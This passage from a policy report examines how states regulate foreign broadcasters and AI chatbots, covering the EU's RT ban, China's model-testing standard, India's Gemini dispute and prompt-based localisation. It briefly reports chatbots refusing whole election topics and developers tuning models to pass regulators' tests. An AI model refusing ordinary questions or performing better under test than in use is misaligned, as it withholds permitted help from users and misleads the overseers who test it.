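RT was more firmly established in France than CGTN was. RT France was based near Paris, and the French regulator, since renamed Arcom, could punish it for breaking broadcasting rules. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the EU's governments, acting through the Council of the EU, added RT and Sputnik to the sanctions against Russia without waiting for Arcom to act. They used their foreign policy powers, which normally serve to freeze assets and restrict trade.

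The Council adopted the ban on 1 March 2022, and it took effect the next day. It suspended the outlets' broadcasting licences and forbade operators in the EU "to broadcast or to enable, facilitate or otherwise contribute to broadcast" the outlets' content, as quoted from the regulation in Global Sanctions' *Advocate General Norkus opinion on meaning of “operator” in Reg 833* (2026). The prohibition covers cable, satellite and the internet. Unlike Ofcom's conditions, it applies whatever a programme contains, so broadcasting a balanced report or a weather forecast from RT is also unlawful.

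RT France asked the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, to annul the measure. The court's Grand Chamber, which is reserved for important cases, dismissed the claim in less than five months. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Grand Chamber of the General Court dismisses RT France’s application* (2022) sets out the judges' reasons. They held that the Council could act even though Arcom also had powers, since only an EU-level measure would apply uniformly. The Council did not have to hear RT France first, because war had broken out and a delay could have made the ban pointless. The judges accepted that the ban limited freedom of expression but thought the limit proportionate. They found sufficient evidence that RT France had justified the invasion in its broadcasts, and no sign of balanced coverage overall.

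Much of this reasoning depends on the war. The judges referred to the extraordinary context and called the harm to RT France's business acceptable because the measure was temporary and reversible. The measure was due to end on 31 July 2022, but the Council has kept renewing it. A government could not easily rely on the judgment to exclude a foreign service over a contested election answer or an insult to a monarch.

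Later cases settled who has to obey the ban. Dutch internet providers challenged it in the General Court and lost in March 2025. The Council had argued that the providers could not bring a case because they had only "an indirect obligation to block" the websites, according to IRIS Merlin (2025). In Germany, prosecutors pursued three people who had put videos from RT's German channel on a free blog that raised €60,000 in donations. Baldari (2026) reported that the Court of Justice ruled in July 2026, more than four years after the ban took effect, that it applies to people who run such a site. The judges departed from the European Commission's guidance, according to Global Sanctions' *European Court of Justice interprets ‘operator’ in Russia Reg 833 broadcast prohibition* (2026).

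### How much of the banned material still got through

Television channels were easier to block than websites because a few satellite and cable companies could switch them off. Blocking a website depends on hundreds of internet providers. Most European providers do it by altering their DNS, the directory that converts a name such as rt.com into the numerical address a computer needs. A browser looking up the site then gets an error or the address of a notice about the block.

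The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a London-based organisation that studies extremism and disinformation, tested these blocks in 2025. It tried 58 web addresses belonging to 26 sanctioned outlets through the three largest internet providers in each of six countries. Its report *Holding the line* (2025) says that blocks stopped only 247 of the 1,044 attempts, just under 24%.

| Country | What the three largest providers blocked, of 58 addresses |
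|---|---|
| Germany | Between 25 and 33 each |
| France | Between 14 and 28 each |
| Italy | One blocked more than two-thirds; the other two blocked none |
| Czech Republic | 17 at the best provider |
| Poland | Fewer than 10 each |
| Slovakia | None |

The headline figure somewhat overstates the failure because it counts obscure and well-known websites equally. Half of the 18 providers blocked rt.com, the best-known address. Only one blocked sputnikglobe.com, which Sputnik had adopted in April 2023. OONI's *Internet sanctions on Russian media*, a study by volunteers and academics who measure internet censorship, had found the new address almost entirely unblocked five months after the move, and little had changed nearly two years after that.

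Much of the trouble arose because the EU's sanctions name organisations but don't list their web addresses, so each country or provider has to work out which addresses belong to them. RT could set up copies of its site under new names, and no one was obliged to detect them as quickly. OONI found that German and Austrian providers blocked at least some of these copies, while Spanish providers did not block the Spanish ones. Slovakia also had a legal gap, because its power to order blocks expired in September 2022 and parliament did not renew it.

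Even a working block is easy to avoid. A phone or browser may use a directory run by Google or another company instead of the internet provider's, sometimes without the user choosing it. When the Institute for Strategic Dialogue sent five requests for one banned address through a German provider, two went to a Russian company's directory and succeeded.

The amount of blocking in a country also seems a poor guide to how many people there visit the sites. Five of the sites each drew more than 50,000 visitors a month from Germany, where providers blocked the most, while none drew more than 30,000 from Italy, where two of the three providers blocked nothing. These figures are estimates from a commercial traffic service, and they do not show how large the German audience would have been without the blocks. Most of the sites had fewer than 1,000 monthly visitors from any of the six countries. Demand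 for the material and whether an outlet publishes in the local language probably matter more than how well providers block the sites.

*Censorship in Democracy* (Caesmann, Goldzycher and colleagues, 2024) examines whether the ban changed what people said, using 775,616 English-language tweets about the war by 133,276 users. It scores each tweet by how close its language was to that of Russian or of Ukrainian government accounts, then compares how the scores changed in five EU countries with how they changed in Britain and Switzerland, which had not yet imposed a ban. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of events that moved opinion everywhere, such as news from the front.

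Among users who had replied to or retweeted the banned outlets before, the average pro-Russian slant fell by 63%. Among everyone else it fell by about 17%. The first group's drop came mostly from the quarter of users who had been most pro-Russian. It faded within days and was statistically indistinguishable from zero by the second week. The most active sharers of pro-Russian material did not cut back, and a very small group at the top may have produced more, perhaps to fill the gap. The study covers only two weeks because Britain then acted against the same outlets and was no longer a useful comparison. Tweets in English are also an unrepresentative sample of debate in Germany or Italy. Still, this is the best evidence on the ban's effect, and it suggests that removing a source reduces the supply of its arguments only until other people start supplying them.

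Chatbots have also become a way for Russian state media to reach people despite blocking. In October 2025 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue published the results of asking ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek 300 questions about the war in Ukraine, in five languages. About 18% of the answers cited media linked to the Russian state, including outlets under EU sanctions. Questions worded to invite a pro-Russian answer produced such citations more than twice as often as neutral ones. A chatbot with a search function can read a copy of an RT article at an unblocked address and summarise it, even for a user who has never heard of RT.

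It is unclear whether this breaks the ban. The phrase "otherwise contribute to broadcast" is broad, and the 2026 ruling shows that the judges do not read the law narrowly. But the institute also noted that a bare link to a sanctioned site, without its content, is not illegal under the EU's law on online platforms. A summary falls between reproducing an article and linking to it, since it passes on the article's substance without showing any of it.

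### Comparing a broadcast with a chatbot's answer

Everyone watching a channel at a given moment sees the same programme, so Ofcom could prove a breach with one recording, and CGTN had to defend the words its presenters had used. A chatbot writes a separate answer for each user, and its answers to the same question vary. Because these exchanges are private, a regulator sees only the answers to its own questions.

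Monitoring an AI model is more like inspecting a sample of a factory's products than watching a broadcast channel, because the model's answers to the same question can vary. If a chatbot recommends a candidate in 2% of its answers to a certain question, a tester who asks 12 times has only about a 22% chance of seeing a recommendation (1 − 0.98¹² ≈ 0.22). Asking 100 times raises the chance to about 87%. If the question came up in ten million conversations, the chatbot would recommend the candidate in about 200,000 of them.

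Canada and India required companies to keep recordings of foreign channels so that officials could check complaints later. A cable company's recordings of Al Jazeera contained no private information about viewers. AI providers often store conversations too, but those records include what users have asked about their health, faith or vote. A duty to keep them for inspection would therefore expose users' private information as well as the service's output.

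Broadcasting rules are also written for services with an editor. Someone at CGTN chose the guests, and Ofcom could tell the channel that its presenter should have summarised the protesters' case. Nobody at an AI company reads an answer before the user does, and the user's wording affects the answer. A provider can instruct its model to include opposing views, which makes balanced answers more likely but does not guarantee them. The broadcasting duty that transfers best is therefore one on the design of the service: which instructions the company gives the model, how often it tests them and how quickly it corrects faults.

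One justification for control is weaker when users ask for the answers. Lithuania defended its order by citing television's particular influence on public opinion, and the judges in RT France's case also stressed the role of audiovisual media. A private reply to one person's question looks more like a conversation or a visit to a library, where democracies give the state much less say. But a single company may be giving similar replies to millions of voters. That is a real concern, though a government has to show that this is happening before it can rely on the argument, whereas television's mass audience is already evident.

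The lesson about jurisdiction applies to AI models with little change. Europe's country-of-origin rule was tolerable because member states had agreed on minimum standards and the home state had a duty to enforce them. Brazil and the United States have no such agreement on what a chatbot may say about candidates. A country that promised to admit any model lawful in its home state would, like Sweden, have no power over the content of a service in its own language and aimed at its own people. CGTN's return also shows the risk of letting a satellite, a data centre or a registered office determine the home state, since a provider can then choose its regulator by changing one of them.

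The German and Lithuanian cases also left receiving states with useful, milder powers. A government that cannot change a foreign model may still decide whether schools and public offices use it, whether a phone company may bundle it with a contract, or whether a local business may build it into a product. These measures reduce the service's reach without requiring anyone to inspect each answer, but they need clear legal authority. The Court of Justice held in June 2025 that a state may not punish internet broadcasters under a law that does not expressly cover them, according to the Institute of European Media Law's *Annual ERA/EMR Conference on European Media Law 2026* (2026). A regulator that tried to fine a chatbot's provider under an old television law would probably meet the same objection.

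An AI provider can vary its instructions by country, so the receiving state has a better chance of getting a local version than it had with a satellite channel, which sends the same feed to a whole continent. But only the provider, or a deployer using its model, can make that change. The state can block a model without help from the company abroad, but it needs that help to get locally compliant answers, so its law has to include requirements for the company.

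## Laws that tell foreign AI providers how their models must behave

A government that wants a foreign model to give locally acceptable answers has to impose a duty on someone it can enforce the law against. Current laws do this in five ways, and most countries combine several.

Some laws require a regulator to approve an AI service before anyone can offer it to the public, much like a broadcasting licence. Others put duties on any company that serves local users, wherever it is based, and regulators usually enforce these after something has gone wrong. Local-representative rules require a foreign provider to name a person or company inside the country to deal with the authorities. Deployer duties apply to local businesses that build a foreign model into their own products, much as Canada once made cable companies responsible for Al Jazeera's content. A government can also attach conditions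 to the AI it buys, which requires no power over the supplier beyond the contract.

The route determines who must comply. Lawmakers decide separately whether to dictate what a model says or only how the company manages risk.

| Law or proposal | Route | Status in late 2026 | Does it dictate what models say? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, generative AI measures | Permission before launch, filing by a company in China, duties on deployers | In force since August 2023; current testing standard since November 2025 | Yes |
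| India, AI advisory | Duties on platforms serving Indian users | Government dropped the permission requirement in March 2024; the revised text is advice | In general terms |
| Russia, draft on cross-border AI | Duties on large foreign services | Proposed in 2026, with bans possible from 2027 | The reported duty concerns data storage |
| EU, AI Act | Duties on anyone serving the EU, local representative | Duties on model providers since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 | Mostly risk management |
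| EU, Digital Services Act | Duties on anyone serving the EU, local representative | Fully in force since February 2024 | Risk management |
| Britain, Online Safety Act | Duties on services with UK users | Main duties in force since 2025 | Only on illegal content and content harmful to children |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Local representative, duties on anyone serving Koreans | In force since January 2026, with no fines for at least a year | No |
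| United States, order on federal AI | Government purchase | In force since July 2025; guidance to agencies since December 2025 | In broad terms, for models the government buys |

### China's permission to operate

Seven Chinese central government bodies, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* in 2023. The measures apply to anyone who uses a generative model to offer text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. They do not cover companies or universities that use a model without offering it to the public.

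Article 4 requires AI services to uphold the "Core Socialist Values", an official list of twelve ideals that includes patriotism, harmony and honesty. It also bans content that other Chinese laws prohibit, such as incitement to subversion, false information and anything that harms the nation's image. The ban on harming the nation's image is a deference norm, and the measures do not define what counts as harm.

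China's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*, released in April 2023, was stricter than the final text. It required generated content to reflect socialist values and banned anything that might disrupt the economic or social order. The final text applies those values to how the service is run and ties forbidden content to existing law. This gives companies slightly more freedom, but Article 9 still makes the provider responsible as the producer of the content. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, correct the model and report to the authorities.

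In China, services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator. In practice, this filing works as a licence, because a company cannot launch a public chatbot until the authorities have accepted the filing. By 11 November 2025 the authorities had accepted 163 models in Beijing alone, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's First Foreign-Invested Enterprise's Large Model Passes State Filing* (2025).

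Under Article 20, if a service provided from abroad does not meet Chinese law, the CAC notifies other agencies, which take "technical measures and other necessary measures" against it, which in practice means blocking it. Many of the penalties for providers come from other laws. Where those laws set no penalty, regulators can issue a warning, then order the provider to correct the fault by a deadline, and suspend the service if it refuses. These steps do little against a company with no presence in China, so a foreign service that stays outside the country has no obvious way to negotiate its compliance.

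### The test a model has to pass

A regulator cannot easily tell whether a chatbot upholds a set of values. China sets out its method for checking this in a national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. The standard (GB/T 45654-2025) is recommended rather than mandatory, as the T indicates, but its stated purpose is to support filing and testing, so a company that wants approval has little reason to ignore it. Alibaba's cloud business, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft it.

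The standard lists 31 risks. Eight concern socialist values, including subversion, separatism and harm to the national image. Nine cover discrimination, five cover commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement, and seven cover violations of other people's rights, such as defamation. The remaining two, inaccurate and useless answers, matter mainly for sensitive uses such as medical information.

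An assessment draws on three banks of test questions.

| What the test measures | Size of question bank | Questions drawn at random | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers free of all 31 risks, as judged by people | At least 2,000 | At least 1,000 | At least 90% |
| Answers free of all 31 risks, as judged by software | The same bank | At least 1,000 | At least 90% |
| Refusal of questions the model should refuse | At least 500 | At least 300 | At least 95% refused |
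| Refusal of questions the model should answer | At least 500 | At least 300 | At most 5% refused |

In the standard, the 2,000 questions belong to the content test, where either a refusal or a harmless answer passes. The 95% refusal requirement applies to a separate, smaller question bank. Press accounts have merged these tests. 9to5Mac's *Apple Intelligence will be tested with 2,000 questions it must not answer* (2025), relaying a Wall Street Journal report, describes one test in which a model must refuse 95% of 2,000 questions.

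The main bank must contain at least 50 questions on each of the 17 risks concerning values and discrimination, and at least 20 on each of the other 14. These quotas account for 1,130 of the 2,000 questions (17 × 50 + 14 × 20), so whoever builds the bank has considerable freedom over the rest. The questions must cover every language the service supports and change at least once a month.

The pass marks set a tolerated error rate, which an absolute ban does not specify. With the smallest permitted samples, a model can still pass if it gives faulty answers to 100 of the 1,000 content questions and answers 15 of the 300 questions it should refuse. The test questions are chosen to cover the risks, so the error rate in ordinary conversation should be much lower. Passing does not excuse bad answers after launch, because the provider must still correct and report illegal content.

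The cap on unnecessary refusals stops a provider from passing by blocking a whole subject, as Meta AI did with Brazilian election questions. A Chinese model fails if it refuses more than 15 of 300 questions that it must answer, which cover the country's political system, beliefs, image, ethnic groups, history and "heroic martyrs". Many of the same words will appear in questions it must refuse, so a provider cannot pass by relying only on a list of banned words.

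A provider cannot meet the standard with an output filter either, because the 90% pass mark applies to what the model produces before any further processing. The provider therefore has to work on the model itself. The standard also requires providers to sample each source of training data and reject it if more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy", a category that includes harm to the national image. A company that trained its model on the worldwide web years ago would find it hard to prove that its sources met this limit.

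The scheme's weakness is that developers can prepare for the tests, and 9to5Mac reports that specialised agencies now help them pass. A model may then do better on typical test questions than on unexpected ones from real users. A note in the English translation of the standard, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, questions how far the authorities can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese developers are competing fiercely and releasing new models quickly.

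### Why foreign companies enter through Chinese partners

Chinese law does not expressly forbid foreign AI services. MoFo Tech's *AI Trends For 2026*, a law firm's briefing, attributes their absence to practical barriers. Only an entity based in China can file an algorithm, and providers must follow strict rules on local data storage and content moderation. Foreign providers therefore prefer to sell to businesses or work with a local partner.

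Chinese regulators have warned that foreign companies face a "difficult and long process" unless they team up with local firms, according to Apple World Today. A senior official at the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) promised foreign device makers a "simple and straightforward approval process" if they used Chinese models that were already approved.

A company that builds an app on another company's filed model can usually register with its local cyberspace authority instead of completing the full filing. *The Complete Guide to China's AIGC Registration*, by AppInChina, a firm that helps foreign companies enter the Chinese market, adds that the app company still needs its own content moderation and user protection. If it alters the model's weights or runs the model independently, it may need a full filing. China thus regulates deployers as well as developers, but requires less of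 deployers that don't change an approved model.

Mercedes-Benz worked with a Chinese partner, the technology company Douyin, which supplies the model behind the voice assistant in the electric CLA car. The assistant's filing passed in November 2025, the first in Beijing by a foreign-owned company. The Mercedes-Benz subsidiary that developed the assistant is a sales and service company. China has less reason to worry about who is really in control than Ofcom had with CGTN, because the CAC also has authority over Douyin.

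Apple's case is similar but has taken longer. iPhones outside China can pass harder questions to ChatGPT, which is not available in China. Alibaba's chairman confirmed in February 2025 that Apple would use his company's AI for its Chinese phones. In March 2026, Apple's AI features appeared on phones in China for a few hours at most, apparently by mistake. The Next Web's *Apple Intelligence briefly goes live in China without approval* quoted a Shanghai lawyer who thought that even this brief release exposed Apple to penalties.

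On 15 July 2026 the CAC published a list of the first seven AI services for phones that it had cleared. Caixin's *China Clears Mobile AI Models, Paving Way for Apple Intelligence* (2026) reported that Apple's and Samsung's were the two foreign ones. Apple then needed network access permits from the industry ministry to put Alibaba's models on its phones, and had received them by mid-October. The government must also approve later updates to the models, according to *Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3* (2026).

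China Daily's *Qwen-powered Apple AI to launch in China in December* (2026) reported that Apple opened a test version to developers on 4 November and promised a public release in December. As of 2 December, Apple had not yet released it to the public. Chinese users will be able to use Qwen, Alibaba's model, through Siri and Apple's writing tools, but they will not get the more advanced Siri that Apple announced in June.

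According to MacDailyNews' *Apple Intelligence features for China scheduled for December public release* (2026), requests that need a data centre also go to servers in China instead of Apple's own private system, and phones sold in mainland China download a content filter. The national standard requires such a filter when a model runs on the device, along with keyword lists that update online and safety logs that the phone can upload or export. These phones keep the Chinese version when their owners travel, so China's requirements will also shape how the models behave abroad.

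Apple has reportedly trained a model specifically for China, rather than only using a partner's. *Apple trains its own AI model for China market with Alibaba's support*, an August 2026 Reuters story in The Standard, attributes this to three unnamed people. Apple would be the first foreign company with approval to offer its own model there. Apple did not comment, and the sources did not make clear how the model would work alongside Qwen.

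If the report is right, Chinese licensing has led one foreign company to build a model for local conditions. The other public examples are of foreign companies adopting Chinese models. Few governments could copy China's approach. Apple has accepted a delay of more than two years because China provides a large share of its revenue, and it could find a partner because Chinese developers make strong models. A smaller country that made the same demands might go without the service.

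### India's dispute over one answer

In February 2024 an Indian user asked Google's Gemini whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. Gemini replied that critics had accused him of policies some experts called fascist, and gave reasons. When the user asked about Donald Trump, its answer was more cautious. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then a junior technology minister, said the answer about Modi broke India's internet rules and several provisions of its criminal law. Google said it had worked quickly to address the problem, and that Gemini was not always reliable on current events and politics.

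On 1 March the technology ministry issued an advisory telling platforms to get explicit government permission before offering Indians any AI model that was unreliable or still being tested. Their models also had to avoid bias, discrimination and threats to the integrity of elections. Start-ups protested, and Chandrasekhar said that the advisory was meant for large platforms. Lawyers doubted that a ministry could use an advisory to create a licensing system that no statute provided for.

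The ministry replaced the advisory on 15 March. Platforms no longer needed permission and could instead label an unreliable model as such, but the wording on bias and elections remained. India has not passed a general AI law since then. Its governance guidelines of November 2025 advised against one for now, and new rules in February 2026 focused on labelling synthetic media and removing unlawful material quickly.

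The advisory did not specify what Gemini should have said about Modi. Gemini could have refused to answer, summarised both sides' views or said "no", and the ministry endorsed none of these. On 12 March Google announced that it was restricting Gemini's answers to questions about the coming Indian election. It had already planned similar limits for the American election, so the dispute may not have been the cause. But refusing the whole subject is a natural response for a company that knows only that one answer angered a minister.

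### Russia's draft

Russia's proposal is mainly a data storage requirement, although its stated aim concerns how AI behaves. CoinGeek (2026), citing the state news agency RIA, reported that the Ministry for Digital Development wanted to protect citizens from "covert manipulation and discriminatory algorithms". Foreign AI tools with more than 500,000 daily users would have to store user information in Russia for three years, and from 2027 the authorities could restrict or ban those that did not comply. The draft still needed review and government approval.

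The lawyer Kirill Dyakov said the proposal covers models that send users' data to developers abroad, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Russians might still use Chinese models such as Qwen or DeepSeek in a closed environment. A data rule like this does not change how a model answers, but it would give Russia grounds to exclude a service without first proving that its answers were manipulative. It would also favour the Russian developers Sberbank and Yandex.

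### European and South Korean duties on foreign providers

The EU's AI Act applies to companies that put AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based. It also applies to some companies whose only link to the EU is that people there use their systems' output. Gmeiner (2026), in *The Brussels Effect and the Limits of Artificial Intelligence Governance*, describes this as a condition of market access. A developer outside the EU that offers a general-purpose model there must usually appoint an authorised representative in the EU.

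Very little of the EU AI Act concerns particular statements a model makes. The Act prohibits manipulative techniques that seriously distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm, and it requires chatbots to make clear that they are machines. Developers of general-purpose models must document them and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable models must also evaluate and reduce "systemic risks", which under the accompanying code of practice include large-scale manipulation of people's beliefs. The developer decides how to reduce these risks, and the Act does not require an answer about a politician to be balanced or respectful.

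The Act also has strict rules for AI systems intended to influence how people vote. A general chatbot that happens to give voting advice does not obviously fit that description. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for such high-risk systems to as late as December 2027.

Gmeiner applies to the Act the theory of the Brussels Effect, which holds that companies often adopt EU standards worldwide because one product costs less to make and maintain than two. Worldwide adoption is plausible for documentation and safety testing, which a developer can do once for all its customers. It is much less likely for rules about speech, since providers can vary the instructions they give a model by country. A provider would also lose users elsewhere if it applied one government's speech rules to everyone.

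The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, deals more directly with elections. Platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate. The Commission's 2024 guidelines recommend that these services' AI tools draw election information from reliable sources and warn users about possible errors. The law was written for services that carry or find other people's content, so it doesn't fit chatbots well. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search function in 2025, and the Commission began considering whether to treat it as a very large search engine.

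Britain's Online Safety Act also fits chatbots poorly. Ofcom explained in November 2024 that the Act covers a chatbot if it searches several websites, lets users share its output with each other, or can generate pornography. Providers of the first two kinds must assess and reduce the risk that users encounter illegal content, and protect children from some legal material, such as encouragement of self-harm. A chatbot that had none of these three features fell outside the Act, and in February 2026 the government promised to close that gap. The impartiality rules that Ofcom applied to RT and CGTN have no counterpart for AI, so a Russian or Chinese chatbot may give British users the kind of one-sided account of a war for which Ofcom would fine a television channel.

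South Korea's AI Basic Act relies more on the local representative. A foreign company must appoint one if its annual revenue exceeds 1 trillion won, its revenue from AI services exceeds 10 billion won, or it averages more than a million daily users in the country. The representative reports to the science ministry and helps the company show that it is meeting its duties on labelling, risk management for the largest models, and safeguards in sensitive uses such as health care and lending.

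An agent gives the government somebody to contact, but has no more control over the model than CGTN's British licence holder had over the channel's programmes. The maximum fine for failing to appoint one is 30 million won, or 0.003% of the revenue that triggers the duty. Large companies will probably comply because appointing an agent is cheap and they value their business in Korea. The same arrangement would give the government little leverage to enforce a costly demand about what a model says.

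### Conditions on what the American government buys

President Trump's order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, sets two principles for the language models that federal agencies buy. Models must be "truth-seeking", which includes being historically accurate and indicating uncertainty. They must also be ideologically neutral, and the order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of a dogma they should not favour. A developer may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

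This behavioural requirement is political in substance, but it does not apply to the versions companies sell to the public. It covers foreign and American suppliers alike, since either can decline the contract. If a supplier fails to correct a breach, an agency can end its contract and charge it for removing the model.

The government's budget office told agencies in December 2025 how to apply the order. Suppliers have to provide documents such as a description of the model and its acceptable-use policy, and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. The order also lets a company meet part of its duty by disclosing its system prompt or test results. In practice, this turns a vague rule about results into a more manageable rule about disclosure, because an agency can check whether it has received a document far more easily than it can prove that a model is neutral.

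Other governments can use this route without creating a new regulator or claiming jurisdiction abroad, but their influence depends on how much they buy. Providers have good reason to make substantial changes to their models for an American federal contract, while a small country's education ministry may have to accept the standard product.

### How precise a norm has to be

To follow a norm, a provider has to turn it into something its engineers can use, such as a sentence in a system prompt, a category for a filter or a set of example answers for training. At some point a person has to decide whether a given answer complies, and that decision falls to the provider if the law does not settle it.

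One practical check of a behavioural rule is to give two trained reviewers the same hundred answers and compare their verdicts. Scientific American's *China's Plans for Humanlike AI Could Set the Tone* (2025) describes draft rules on humanlike chatbots that China published in December 2025. The draft requires a service to remind users every two hours that they are talking to an AI, and reviewers would rarely disagree about whether it had done so. They could easily disagree about whether a chatbot espouses core socialist values, which the draft also requires.

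A 90% score means little until somebody has defined a bad answer. The Chinese standard leaves much of that work to whoever runs the assessment, who must write procedures for recognising each of the 31 risks. Luo and Dan (2023), in *A Practitioner's Guide to China's New Generative AI Reg*, suggest that parts of the 2023 measures may be deliberately vague, which leaves room for later guidance. Vague rules also encourage caution, because a company that does not know exactly what is prohibited will avoid even borderline content.

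Chinese developers can cope because they deal with the regulator continually, know the country's taboos and can hire agencies familiar with what examiners expect. A foreign provider with one lawyer in the country has none of these advantages. Google could not have worked out from India's advisory which descriptions of Modi were acceptable, and an instruction to "avoid bias" would not have settled this for Gemini either.

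A provider needs to know which subjects and dates a rule covers, what error rate the regulator will accept, and how the regulator will measure it. It also needs examples of answers that comply and answers that break the rule. China's list of questions that a model must not refuse is worth borrowing, even for a democratic purpose. For example, an election authority could require a chatbot to explain how to register to vote and who the candidates are, and test this alongside any ban on favouring a candidate.

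Precise rules are easier to evade. A chatbot barred from naming the best candidate, for example, could still describe the ideal one in such detail that only one person fits. Regulators can respond by adding examples of prohibited behaviour as new evasions appear, provided they give companies time to adjust.

Deference norms are the hardest to write down. A government can state in one line how a model must address a king, and a provider could add that line to a system prompt the same day. Requiring the model to be respectful when it answers questions about his reign would take hundreds of examples, and the government would have to put in writing which facts it wanted a foreign company to leave out.

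## Localising behaviour with system prompts and filters

A provider can adapt its chatbot to a country's rules without changing the model's weights. The service detects the user's country, adds instructions for that country to the system prompt, limits which websites its search function may use, and filters requests and answers. This is the cheapest form of localisation, but each step can go wrong.

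### Working out the user's country

To work out a user's country, the service usually starts with their internet address, because databases match blocks of addresses to countries. It may also have a billing address, a phone number or the country of the user's app store account, but these clues can conflict. A Brazilian on holiday in Lisbon, for example, connects from Portugal but has a Brazilian billing address, and may be about to vote in a Brazilian election. Company networks that route traffic through an office abroad cause similar errors, even when nobody is trying to avoid a rule.

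Lawmakers can reduce the confusion by specifying whom a rule applies to. A Brazilian election rule protects voters, so it makes sense to apply it to Brazilians in Lisbon and not to Portuguese tourists in Rio. A ban on insulting a monarch normally covers everyone in the country. Apple avoided the question in China by tying its restrictions to the phone.

A developer loses most clues to users' locations when they reach its model through another company's product. If a bank's help desk runs on an American model, the developer receives the customer's message from the bank's server, which may be in a third country, and learns where the customer is only if the bank passes that on.

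The language of a question is a poor substitute for naming the country. In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) put 44 questions to 32 models in 12 languages without naming a country. The correct answers, such as the emergency phone number or the legal drinking age, differ across the 49 places the test covers. In languages other than English, the American answer came up 50% of the time, compared with the 26% expected if the models had favoured no country among those that share a language. Usually the model added the American answer to a correct local one, but in 6.5% of responses the American answer replaced the local one. Asked in French when "the constitution" was signed, one model gave the date of the American constitution.

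Small countries that share a language with larger ones fare worst. In Spanish, the models favoured answers for Mexico, Spain, Argentina and the United States over those for Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador. If a model had to guess the country from the language, a Honduran rule would often fail to apply. Naming the country removes the ambiguity, but some American bias remains. Among the models that answered more than 70% of questions correctly with the country named, the more accurate ones gave the American answer in a larger share of their errors.

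### What naming the country brings out

Once the service has decided which country applies, it can add a line about that country to the system prompt. Even just naming the country affects the answers, because models often leave out local information they have. GPT-4o answered orange when asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, but correctly answered green when asked about pumpkins in Japan.

Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, measured this gap for seven models by comparing accuracy on an English question that began with a line such as "I live in Turkey" with accuracy on the same question in the local language, such as Turkish, without that line. Accuracy was usually more than 10 percentage points higher on the English version, and 68 points higher for one small model tested in Bengali. Larger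 models had smaller gaps. Because the two versions also differ in language, some of the difference may reflect weaker Bengali rather than unused knowledge. But adding a single local word, such as the name of a dish or a currency, closed much of the gap.

Naming the country also made the models' writing more stereotyped. Veselovsky and colleagues had the models write 30 short stories from each of 24 prompts, and the stories were more alike when the prompt mentioned a country. The effect was small, and barely measurable for GPT-4o. The team got more varied stories by altering a model's internal activity, which requires access to its weights. A provider that adds the user's country to every conversation may therefore get slightly more stereotyped answers, even when they have nothing to do with local law.

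### Answering as a person from another country

Attitudes are harder to localise than facts. Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, gave eight models the psychologist Geert Hofstede's 24-question survey for comparing national cultures. The system prompt told the model that it was an average person from China, France, India, Iran, Japan or the United States, or simply an average person. Each model completed the survey 50 times under each prompt, with its randomness set to the maximum to imitate the variety of a population.

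The answers give scores on six dimensions, including individualism and attitudes to authority, each on a scale of roughly 0 to 100. The distance between a model and a country is the sum of the absolute differences between the model's scores and those of the country's human respondents on the six dimensions.

Naming the country reduced the total distance for seven of the eight models. Across the six countries, DeepSeek-V3.1's total fell from 1,037 to 792, GPT-5's from 1,174 to 1,006, and GPT-4.1's only from 1,015 to 978, while Llama 3.1's rose from 699 to 962. The average error across all eight models fell from about 28 points per dimension to 25, but Luther and Brown count only an error of 15 or less as strong alignment. Results got slightly worse for Iran and clearly worse for France. When told to be French, all eight models scored closer to the Americans than to the French.

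Power distance, the dimension closest to deference, concerns how far people accept unequal power. One of its questions is how often subordinates are afraid to contradict their boss. The table gives each country's power distance relative to the United States, calculated from Hofstede's published scores for people and from Luther and Brown's for three of the models. Differences are safer to use here than raw scores because the researchers adjusted the scale to centre it on the models' answers.

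| Points above the United States | People | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4 | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 40 | 78 | 25 | 11 |
| India | 37 | 84 | 27 | 28 |
| France | 28 | 47 | −20 | −1 |
| Iran | 18 | 91 | 40 | 17 |
| Japan | 14 | 74 | 22 | 22 |

GPT-5 got the direction of the difference right for every country but its size badly wrong. Iranians scored 18 points above Americans in the survey, but GPT-5's imitation of Iranians scored 91 points above its imitation of Americans. Claude Opus 4 made the French less deferential than Americans, although the survey found the opposite. DeepSeek-V3.1 was almost exactly right about Iran but missed most of the difference for China, where its developer is based. A government that relied on this kind of instruction would get exaggerated differences from one provider and hardly any change from another. The survey was also about bosses, so it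 is only a rough guide to how a model would write about a king.

The exaggeration may come from the models' training data. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) notes that a country label can pull answers towards what people there think or towards what others say about them, and that the results look the same either way. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) found that models told to imitate a country's people gave much more uniform answers than real respondents did. A population divided over how much respect a ruler deserves would therefore get a chatbot with one standard attitude.

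### Prompting in the local language

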